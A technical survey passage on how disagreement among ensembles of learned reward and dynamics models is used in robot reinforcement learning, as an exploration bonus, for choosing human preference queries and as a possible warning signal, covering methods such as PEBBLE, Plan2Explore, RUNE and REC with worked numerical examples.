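# Reward-ensemble disagreement in robot learning: exploration bonus and warning signal

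## Learned rewards, ensembles and what their disagreement measures

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a running score of how well it is doing, but for many jobs nobody can write a formula for that score. Engineers can instead train a neural network, called a reward model, on human judgments of the robot's behaviour to produce the score. They often train several reward models for the same job, each starting from different random weights, and call the set an ensemble. How closely the members' scores match varies with the behaviour. The spread of their scores for one state and action is their disagreement, which takes very little computation once the ensemble exists. Robot-learning researchers use disagreement in several ways, two of which may conflict.

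### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the robot is in some state $s$ (its joint angles, say, and the position of the cup it should pick up), takes an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$. The rule that picks actions from states is the policy. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

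$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The designer's intentions enter this procedure only through $r$, so if a strange way of moving earns a high return, the algorithm may well find it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and the walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When 200 human answers replaced that reward, the walker used both legs.

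Demonstrations are an alternative when a person can give them, but few people can demonstrate a gait for a body with many joints and no human shape. People can usually still tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability by showing people two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better, a request called a preference query. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. Contractors answered an average query in three to five seconds, and about 700 answers brought the learner close to its performance with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks.

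A comparison contains no score, so something has to link the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It takes the reward model's scores $\hat r$, adds them up over each clip, and gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 0:

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}.$$

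The gap between the two clips' total scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other, much as the gap between two Elo ratings in chess gives the chance of a win. Suppose the four steps of clip 1 score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, a total of 1.5, and the four steps of clip 0 total 0.5. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.73$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the person gave. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ and the update is small. If the person picks clip 0, the loss is about 1.31, and a larger update raises clip 0's scores and lowers clip 1's. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns 0.73 into 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

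The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 0.3 to the reward at every step changes no prediction. Human comparisons of such clips therefore cannot determine the overall level of the learned reward, which makes disagreement between ensemble members harder to interpret.

### The training loop

Fitting the reward model once and never updating it can produce bad behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their queries at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then moved on to behaviour those clips did not contain. This is a case of reward failure, in which the learned reward gives a high score to something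 people would not approve of.

So the judgments have to keep pace with the policy. PEBBLE, the algorithm from the one-legged walker experiment, is the common base for later work on how to arrange this, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe most recent methods as building on the same type of learner. It begins with a phase that involves no human input. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and a person can say little about two clips of that, so PEBBLE first pays the robot for reaching states far from the ones it has already visited. (The payment is the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored state.)

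The robot then acts under its current policy, and the algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer, along with the reward model's score for it. At intervals, the algorithm draws pairs of clips from the buffer, sends them to the teacher as preference queries, and fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far. Because the stored scores came from an older reward model, PEBBLE recomputes all of them, which lets it keep learning from old experience as the reward changes. The policy trains on the relabelled buffer and the cycle repeats, with new queries until the query budget (the total number of queries the teacher will answer) runs out. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries performed as well as the same learner given the true reward.

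The teacher in that comparison was a script that had access to the benchmark's true reward and always preferred the clip with the higher total. Using a script lets researchers collect answers quickly, run many experiments and measure the outcome exactly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, used 500 to 2,000 queries for walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for manipulation tasks such as pressing a button. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, a person would need about 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 queries.

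Christiano and colleagues had feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment. Much of the rest presumably resembles the judged clips, but some of it does not, and a reward model's scores for that behaviour are the least supported by feedback.

### Why the members of an ensemble differ

PEBBLE trains three reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, and averages their scores. The spread among those scores is informative only if the models can differ. Christiano and colleagues gave each model its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeated some answers and omitted others. This may be unnecessary with neural networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that different random starting weights and a shuffled data order were enough,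 and that resampling made results worse because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reward a robot for disagreement among its reward models. They use the simpler method, training three networks on the same answers with different starting weights and different random batches.

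Random starts work because, as *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports, networks trained from different starting weights end up differing in their predictions and not only in their weights. All members are trained to reproduce the same answers on the judged clips, which pulls their scores together there. Away from those clips, the training loss does not directly constrain the scores, so each one depends on how that network extrapolates.

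For $N$ reward models with mean score $\bar r(s,a)$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat r_i(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)\bigr)^2}.$$

For example, three reward models might score a robot's attempts to pick up a cup. When the gripper is just above the handle, a position that appears in many judged clips, the models might give 0.62, 0.58 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.016. When the gripper is upside down under the table, a position that appears in no judged clip, they might give 0.90, 0.10 and −0.40, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.54, some thirty times larger. The larger spread is enough to indicate that the second position is unfamiliar, without anyone labeling it as such.

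Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on images of handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The uncertainty of the combined prediction rose, as expected, but the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An input can be new in a way that matters to people and still lead every member to the same wrong answer, in which case they don't disagree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so experiments are needed to check whether it identifies unfamiliar ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) likewise treats the idea that members disagree more on unfamiliar data as a hypothesis to be tested.

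Disagreement also depends on how the ensemble is built. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared independently trained networks with a more efficient design whose members share most of their weights. On handwritten digits, the independent networks disagreed substantially, while the weight-sharing members hardly disagreed at all, whether the test images were familiar, altered or completely unfamiliar. Low disagreement in a weight-sharing ensemble is therefore very weak evidence that an input is familiar.

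Reward models add another difficulty because the Bradley–Terry formula does not fix the overall level of their scores. Two models could rank every pair of equally long clips identically while one scores each step 0.3 higher than the other. The standard deviation of their scores would then show disagreement, even though the models agree on every comparison a person could be asked to make. Christiano and colleagues rescale each model's scores before averaging them. Liang and colleagues confine scores to the range from −1 to 1, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

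### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be uncertain because knowledge is missing (epistemic uncertainty) or because the thing being predicted is itself random (aleatoric uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could resolve only the second uncertainty, by checking a dictionary.

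Preference queries involve both noise in people's answers and gaps in what the reward model has learned. Suppose two clips are about equally good and people's choices split evenly between them. After enough answers, all three reward models will predict a probability near 0.50 for that pair, with a spread close to zero. For another pair, from an unjudged region, the models might predict 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. The average is again 0.50, but the standard deviation is 0.37. Disagreement distinguishes the two pairs when the average does not, which is the main reason to prefer it as a measure of what the reward model has yet to learn. Noise can still affect disagreement indirectly when there are few answers, because a handful of mistaken ones can make the models' predictions differ. That effect should fade as answers accumulate, but mistakes also cause other problems. In B-Pref, PEBBLE often performed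 poorly with a simulated teacher that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that "reducible" depends on what one is allowed to change, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly ties it to what counts as knowledge. For example, a reward model might receive the gripper's position but not the contents of the cup. If people mark down clips in which the coffee spills, their answers will seem random given the model's inputs. Collecting more answers won't reduce that apparent randomness, but adding a camera that shows the cup would.

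In this example all the members would roughly agree on middling scores. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty as epistemic if it comes from having too little data to find the best model of a given type or from not knowing whether that type is right. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), the term in machine learning usually refers to the first kind, uncertainty about a model's parameters that more training data would reduce. An ensemble of networks with the same architecture and inputs measures roughly that kind only.

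### Three uses for one number

The oldest use of ensemble disagreement is to choose which questions to ask. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and asking the teacher next about the input on which they disagree most. Its simplest illustration is a game in which the learner guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and the teacher says whether each guess is too high or too low. Ten random guesses leave an interval about one sixth of the original length on average, because most later guesses fall where the answer is already known, while ten guesses that each halve the interval leave less than a thousandth. In a harder problem, the learner cannot compute the halfway point, but it can look for an input that splits its committee evenly, which approaches exact halving as the committee grows. The paper assumes that the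 teacher makes no mistakes and that the learners can represent the rule, so all disagreement comes from what the learners don't yet know, and every answer reduces it.

Human teachers and reward models satisfy neither assumption, and the gains are less consistent. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which their three models' predictions varied most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. In the PEBBLE experiments, selecting by disagreement helped a four-legged walker and made no difference on simpler bodies. Both groups measured the spread of predicted preferences between two clips. A constant shift in one model's scores cancels out of that measure, but it does affect the standard deviation of the scores for a single state and action.

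Choosing queries only sorts through what the robot has already done, but disagreement can also change what it does, through an exploration bonus. This is extra reward, given during training, for visiting states about which the models are uncertain, and the size of the disagreement can set the size of the bonus. Some methods use models of the robot's dynamics instead of reward models, training an ensemble to predict the robot's next state and basing the bonus on the spread among the predictions. This spread, called dynamics disagreement, reflects uncertainty about what will happen, while reward disagreement, the spread among reward models, reflects uncertainty about what people want.

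The third use of disagreement is as an alarm. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested acting on a network's prediction when its confidence is high and turning to something else, such as a person, when it is low. For a robot with a learned reward, a monitor would track the reward disagreement and raise an alarm when it exceeds some threshold. The reasoning is that a policy's high scores may be mistaken in a region no one has judged.

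A monitor of this kind treats rising reward disagreement as a warning, while an exploration bonus based on the same quantity trains the robot to increase it. If disagreement rises during training, the learned reward may be failing, or the bonus may be working as intended. It is therefore unclear whether one measure can serve both purposes at once.

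## Rewarding a robot for disagreement about what will happen next

Disagreement can serve as an exploration bonus even without a reward model. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained an ensemble to predict what a robot would observe next and used the spread of its predictions as the robot's only reward. They adapted the idea from query by committee, but a robot can't pick from a list the input that the models disagree on most. It has to move to reach that input, so it needs a policy that seeks out disagreement.

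### The variance bonus

Each of the five models in the ensemble takes the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation $x_{t+1}$. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the robot's experience. When the observations are images, a separate network first condenses each one into a shorter list of numbers, and the models predict that list instead of the pixels. For $K$ models with mean prediction $\bar f$, the bonus is the variance

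$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert f_i(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a robot pushes a mug and the models predict how many centimetres it will slide. For a push the robot has often tried, they might predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, which gives a bonus of 0.004. If the mug is lying on its side and might roll, they might predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a bonus of 2, five hundred times as large.

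The robot acts and adds its new experience to the training data, the models retrain, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more bonus. Familiar pushes soon stop earning a bonus, because all five models have trained on their outcomes and agree on them, so the policy has to find other actions.

### The noisy-TV problem

An older curiosity method uses a single model and rewards the robot for prediction error, the gap between what the model predicts and what then happens. This method fails when the robot finds something random. If a television in a maze shows random images, the robot can keep earning a high reward by staying in front of it, because no amount of training makes the next image predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

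Prediction-error and disagreement rewards behave differently when a light is randomly on (1) or off (0) with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average, 0.5, so its squared error, which is the prediction-error reward, stays at 0.25 however long it trains. Five such models all end up predicting close to 0.5, so the disagreement bonus nearly disappears. If each model simply averages its own resampled data, the variance among their predictions is roughly 0.25 divided by the number of observations, or 0.0025 after 100 observations and 0.000025 after 10,000.

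An outcome doesn't have to be truly random to cause this problem. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, whose positions after each movement are too hard to predict. A robot rewarded for prediction error could keep playing with the keys and never try another object.

Better learning doesn't stop an agent from seeking out randomness that teaches it nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between learning whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display switched on. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, so watching it reveals nothing new. Under two standard prediction-based rewards, every optimal policy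 chooses the display, whatever the discount factor.

In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained an extra network to estimate how large the prediction error normally is in a given situation. They rewarded simulated robot arms only for error above that level, so an error that is always high brings little reward. Disagreement has a similar effect without estimating a normal level, but it requires training several models.

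Pathak and colleagues first tested their version on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after many examples, prediction error gave a higher reward for the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both digits. In a simulated 3D maze where the agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal, the two methods performed about equally, but disagreement did better once the researchers added a television whose channel the agent could change. It also did better on Atari games that repeated the previous action half the time instead of using the chosen one, although it started more slowly in Pong.

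In a more recent paper, *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference. They added random distractions to three gridworld tasks, and the agent's own actions affected those distractions. Success rates fell to near zero for methods without an ensemble, while Plan2Explore, a 2020 algorithm that rewards disagreement, kept solving the tasks.

Models that agree may still be unable to predict what comes next. In the digit experiment, no model could tell which digit would follow a 1, yet the models' disagreement was close to zero. Low disagreement indicates only that more data of the same kind would hardly change the predictions, which can all be wrong if the models share an error.

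### A robot arm with no task

The bonus does not depend on the next observation, so an algorithm can compute the bonus for an action before the robot takes it. Pathak and colleagues used this to train the policy directly by calculating how a small change in the action would change the bonus. That made learning fast enough for a real seven-joint Sawyer arm.

The arm faced a table with three objects on it. The policy used a camera image to choose where to touch the table, at which of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push. There were about 1.6 million possible actions. Touching an object earned no reward in itself. The researchers trained the arm with 20 objects and, after 700 interactions, tested it on ten others. The arm made contact with an object in about 67% of 80 attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

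The gap between 67% and 1% probably overstates the advantage of disagreement. The prediction-error policy learned through REINFORCE, a slow trial-and-error algorithm, while the disagreement policy used the direct method. In a simulated version of the task, with the same disagreement bonus, the direct method learned about ten times faster than REINFORCE. The comparison with random actions doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the bonus can teach a real arm to reach for objects. But each attempt was a single grasp or push, and the direct method was tested only over short horizons.

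### Plan2Explore

Many tasks require a robot to take a series of uninteresting steps before it reaches anything new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Plan2Explore algorithm for this case. In the first of its two phases, the robot has no task.

In that phase, the robot learns a world model, a network that condenses camera images into a compact internal state $s_t$ and predicts how each action changes it. The world model can then generate imagined sequences of states without moving the robot. Five small networks train alongside it. Each takes $s_t$ and $a_t$ and predicts $h_{t+1}$, a list of 1,024 numbers that encodes the next image. If $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average, the bonus is

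$$D(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar\mu(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2.$$

An exploration policy trains entirely on imagined sequences, where it learns to reach states that are likely to lead to high disagreement many steps later. The robot follows this policy in the environment and adds what it observes to the stored data. The world model, the five networks and the policy then train again.

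Planning ahead matters because the bonus fades as states become familiar. A method that scores a state only after the robot has visited it tends to send the robot back to places that are no longer new. When Sekar and colleagues limited planning to one step beyond the stored data, the average score on eight tasks fell from 644 to 259.

The second phase begins when someone supplies a reward function. The algorithm uses it to label the stored data, trains a network to predict the reward from the internal state, and trains a separate task policy on imagined sequences to maximise the predicted reward. The exploration policy only gathers data, and the task policy gets no reward for disagreement. This separation could also help keep disagreement usable as a warning signal.

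### From information gain to variance

Sekar and colleagues derive the bonus from expected information gain, which measures how much the next observation should reveal about the true dynamics. If $w$ stands for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, the gain from taking a given action in a given state is

$$\text{gain}=H(h_{t+1})-H(h_{t+1}\mid w).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the robot knew the dynamics perfectly. For a noisy television that the robot already understands, both terms are high but equal, so their difference is zero.

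To estimate the gain, Sekar and colleagues treat the five networks as equally likely to be correct and assume the same fixed amount of Gaussian noise around each prediction. The second term is then constant, so only the first can affect the choice of action. The first term is the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians centred on the networks' predictions, and it grows as those predictions move apart. That entropy has no exact formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the five predictions instead.

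For this last step, Joseph and colleagues approximate the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same variance, which gives an upper bound on the gain. For one predicted number, with variance $V$ among the networks and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the bound is $\tfrac12\ln(1+V/\sigma^2)$. It rises with $V$, so it ranks individual actions in the same order as Plan2Explore does, but it grows only logarithmically, while the Plan2Explore bonus grows in proportion to $V$. Joseph and colleagues also point out that an ensemble treats uncertainty about how the world works as uncertainty about which member is right. With five members, finding out which one is right gives at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, however far apart their predictions are.

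Joseph and colleagues mainly criticize Plan2Explore for scoring every step separately. An imagined route through a maze can collect the full bonus repeatedly at one uncertain junction, even if a single visit would resolve most of the uncertainty. They subtract the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the route already account for. On one gridworld task, this produced about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.

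Viteri and colleagues find that an agent maximising some information-gain rewards can end up with a less informative policy than it could have chosen. They also prove that maximising the undiscounted total gain avoids this problem if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none of them out in advance.

### How well the task policies performed

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, with only camera images as input. In the zero-shot test, the robot explored for 3.5 million steps without a reward, then trained its task policy without further interaction. In the few-shot test, which covered eight of the tasks, the robot had 1 million steps to explore and 150,000 to practice the task. The comparison included Dreamer, a similar learner that received the task reward throughout. The maximum score is 1,000.

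| What guided data collection | Zero-shot average, 20 tasks | Few-shot average, 8 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Task reward (Dreamer) | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score in the zero-shot test and 92% in the few-shot test, but results varied a lot between tasks. In the zero-shot test, it scored 433 to Dreamer's 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. On four of the 20 tasks, exploring with random actions led to a better task policy than Plan2Explore did. This is not very surprising, since the bonus doesn't favour the states a particular task will need.

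One round of this exploration can serve several tasks. With a simulated cheetah, Dreamer collected data while learning to run forward, and its world model was then about as useful as one trained on random exploration for running backward or flipping in either direction. The world model from Plan2Explore supported all four tasks.

The method has performed reasonably well against later ones. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 exploration rewards using the Plan2Explore recipe and a newer world model. Disagreement was among the best on 25 simulated control tasks. Across nine settings, its average gain was 19.8%, compared with 10.7% for the method of Joseph and colleagues, so the correction for repeated steps does not always help. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, disagreement did worse than both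 simple prediction error and a reward that combines long-term novelty with a memory of recent states.

### Cars, simulated and real

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) applied the method to CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained an exploration policy for 500,000 steps in one town, about 14 hours of simulated driving, with disagreement among eight predictors as the only reward. They then froze the policy and tested it on fixed routes, counting a drive as successful only if the car finished without a collision, lane violation or similar fault. The policy succeeded on 75.7% of drives in the training town and 73.2% in a town it had never visited. Of two policies trained on forms of prediction error, one fell from 62.6% in the training town to 48.6% in the new town, and the other fell from 68.6% to 55.8%.

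The policy was rewarded only for disagreement, yet it learned to stay in its lane, probably partly because of the rules for ending an episode. Training episodes stopped when the car crashed, crossed a lane marking, left the road or drove the wrong way, and the car then lost all the bonus it could have earned later. The designers' preferences therefore influenced the policy through these rules, although the reward did not include them.

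Khanzada and Kwon next copied the exploration policy and trained the copy on a task reward for 10,000 steps. On collision avoidance in the new town, the copy succeeded in 94.8% of drives, compared with 88.4% for a learner that had received the task reward for all 510,000 steps. On lane following in the new town, one of the prediction-error methods did slightly better than the copy, with 95.0% compared with 93.7%. The tests used two simulated towns, simplified camera images and nine combinations of steering and throttle, with no brake.

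*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) added a dynamics model's uncertainty to the task reward, so that a single policy had to both explore and do the task. With this bonus, a real radio-controlled car learned to drift into a parking position in 20 episodes. Without it, the same learner succeeded in only one of five attempts and otherwise ended up not moving. The task reward was sparse, so a stationary car had little to learn from.

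Few examples so far use real hardware. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains robot world models on data from autonomous play, curiosity-driven data collection often takes place in simulation, and matching that scale on real robots remains a major bottleneck.

### What this means for a reward monitor

A bonus for dynamics disagreement shrinks as the robot explores, because the result of each action gives the predictors a training label they were missing, without anyone having to answer a query. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, measured this effect on a simulated pendulum with no task reward. After each episode, they checked the model's uncertainty at 100 random combinations of state and action, not just those on the pendulum's path, and found that it fell across the whole space. In a second experiment, the robot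 had to balance a pole on a cart and received both a task reward and a bonus. It visited states with higher model uncertainty than two methods without a bonus did, but this uncertainty still declined over time. High dynamics disagreement early in training is therefore expected, and a later fall suggests that exploration is working.

Plan2Explore explores without a reward model, so a high bonus can't come from an error in a learned reward, and the exploration policy isn't rewarded for making reward models disagree. *SENSEI* (2025), by contrast, combines model uncertainty with a learned reward for interesting states, derived from a vision-language model's comparisons of images. It collected more task reward during exploration than Plan2Explore, but errors in the learned reward can affect where the robot goes.

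Where the separation holds, exploration can still affect a reward monitor indirectly. States that are new to the dynamics models will often be new to the reward models too, so reward disagreement may also rise. A monitor that averages reward disagreement over all the stored data could then raise an alarm about behaviour the task policy never produces. The exploration data may also be useful, because it offers a wider choice of clips for preference queries.

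Low dynamics disagreement doesn't mean that the learned reward is reliable. A robot might push cups off a table a thousand times during exploration, until the predictors agree on how a cup falls and the bonus for pushing one is almost gone. If no person has judged a clip of a falling cup, the reward models still have no new data on whether people mind.

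## Rewarding a robot for disagreement about what people want

With an exploration bonus based on reward disagreement, the robot would keep earning a bonus for pushing the cup as long as the reward models scored the result differently, no matter how well it could predict the fall. In the best case, the robot produces clips of falling cups, a person judges some of them, and those judgments bring the models' scores closer together.

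The methods RUNE, REC and UBP2 all use such a bonus. It is small in RUNE and much larger in REC, while UBP2 combines it with bonuses for two other kinds of uncertainty. RUNE phases the bonus out on a fixed schedule, UBP2 stops it when the query budget runs out, and REC never ends it.

### RUNE

Liang and colleagues built RUNE, short for Reward Uncertainty for Exploration, on top of PEBBLE. At each step $t$, the robot receives the average score of its three reward models plus a weighted spread:

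$$r^{\text{total}}_t=\bar r(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\sigma(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

The weight $\beta_t$ starts at $\beta_0=0.05$ and shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ at every training step, so the reward gradually comes to depend mostly on the average score. Liang and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for $\rho$, which halve the weight in about 690, 6,900 and 69,000 steps.

Unlike disagreement about dynamics, the spread doesn't shrink just because the robot keeps visiting a state. RUNE retrains its reward models only after a round of queries, when it also recomputes the stored spreads. Between rounds, a robot that keeps turning its gripper upside down earns the same spread each time, and its bonus falls only because $\beta_t$ does. Liang and colleagues expect the spread to approach zero, but only as the teacher answers more queries.

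The bonus is also small. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three scores, using the formula given earlier, is at most about 0.94, when two are near one limit and the third is near the other. The bonus therefore can't exceed 0.047 per step. Average scores can differ by almost 2, so the bonus matters mainly when two options have similar averages.

Suppose state A has an average score of 0.60 and a spread of 0.05, while state B has an average of 0.57 and a spread of 0.70. At the start of training, A is worth $0.60+0.05\times0.05=0.6025$ and B is worth $0.57+0.05\times0.70=0.605$, so the robot slightly prefers B. Once the weight $\beta_t$ has halved, A is worth about 0.601 and B about 0.588. The preference switches when $\beta_t$ falls to about 0.046, which takes roughly 80, 800 or 8,000 steps, depending on $\rho$. If B's average score were 0.55, the bonus would never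 be large enough for the robot to prefer B.

The bonus probably has more influence early on, when the reward models have few answers to learn from and may give many states similar average scores.

### How much RUNE's bonus helps

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. They gave each task two query budgets, one half the size of the other, and ran each version five times. The table shows average success rates at the end of training.

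| Task | Larger budget | PEBBLE | With RUNE | Smaller budget | PEBBLE | With RUNE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 500 | 80% | 100% |
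| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 500 | 86% | 99% |

Across the six tasks, RUNE raised the average from 90% to 97% with the larger budgets and from 82% to 95% with the smaller ones. RUNE with half the queries did slightly better than PEBBLE with all of them. The bonus also helped Preference PPO, which combines a learned reward with PPO, a common algorithm that trains only on the policy's most recent experience. Its success rate at pressing a button rose from 46% to 64% with 20,000 queries and from 35% to 51% with 10,000.

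Some of these gains depend on very few runs. PEBBLE's 80% on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The same is true of its 80% on Door Close. RUNE also had a tuning advantage, because Liang and colleagues tried several decay rates and reported the best results, while PEBBLE has no decay rate to tune. Still, RUNE never did worse than PEBBLE in these 12 comparisons, which would be surprising if the bonus had no effect.

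Liang and colleagues also gave PEBBLE three other exploration bonuses, with the same starting weight and choice of decay rates. One rewarded states far from those already visited, one rewarded prediction error, and one rewarded disagreement among five dynamics models. All three sped up learning, but less than RUNE's bonus did. RUNE's bonus also took less computation than the two based on predicting the next state, since it needs no networks beyond the reward models. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

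RUNE's reward models also ended up closer to the true reward. In a separate test on Window Close, cutting the number of queries in each round from 50 to 10 sharply reduced PEBBLE's final success rate, while RUNE's stayed high.

A later test by another group found a less consistent advantage for RUNE. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran RUNE and PEBBLE five times on six Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher. After a million steps, RUNE averaged 60% and PEBBLE 53%. RUNE did much better at opening a window (60% against 20%) but much worse at locking a door (54% against 82%). It was also slightly worse at unlocking a door, a task on which Liang and colleagues had found an improvement.

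Ni and colleagues also added RUNE's bonus to MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the robot's estimates of future reward match the teacher's answers. This raised the average success rate from 54% to 70%. The two groups' results suggest that a small bonus for reward disagreement usually helps, but they don't guarantee that it will help on a given task.

SENIOR's bonus decays in the same way as RUNE's, but it is highest in places that the robot has rarely visited and that people seem to prefer, judging by the preference data. RUNE's bonus can be high in places that resemble nothing in that data. SENIOR averaged 86% when added to PEBBLE and 97% when added to MRN. It also chooses preference queries differently, picking clips with a lot of movement in clearly different directions, so these results can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

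### REC: a larger, random bonus

In REC, short for Reward Ensemble under Confidence, the bonus has a random size. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, developed the method to teach a drone manoeuvres such as the powerloop, a continuous series of vertical loops. At each step, the drone receives

$$r_t=\bar r(o_t,a_t)+|X_t|,\qquad X_t\sim\mathcal N\bigl(0,\sigma^2(o_t,a_t)\bigr),$$

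where $o_t$ is what the drone observes and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores from five reward models. The number $X_t$ comes from a normal distribution that widens as the models disagree more. Since the formula uses its absolute value, disagreement can only add to the reward.

The average of $|X_t|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The factor of 0.8 is 16 times the weight that RUNE gives to the spread at the start of training, though this comparison is rough because the two methods' scores may be on different scales. In the earlier example, state A would be worth about 0.64 on average and state B about 1.13, so the drone would strongly prefer B.

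REC also changes how the reward models learn from answers. For each clip, it adds up the average scores to get a total $\mu$ and adds up the squared spreads to get a variance $v$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0 is then

$$P(1\succ 0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{v_1+v_0}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts the gap between the totals, measured relative to the uncertainty, into a probability. Take two clips of four steps each, with totals of 1.5 and 0.5. If the spread at every step is 0.5, the predicted probability is about 0.76. If the spread is 0.05, the probability is practically 1.

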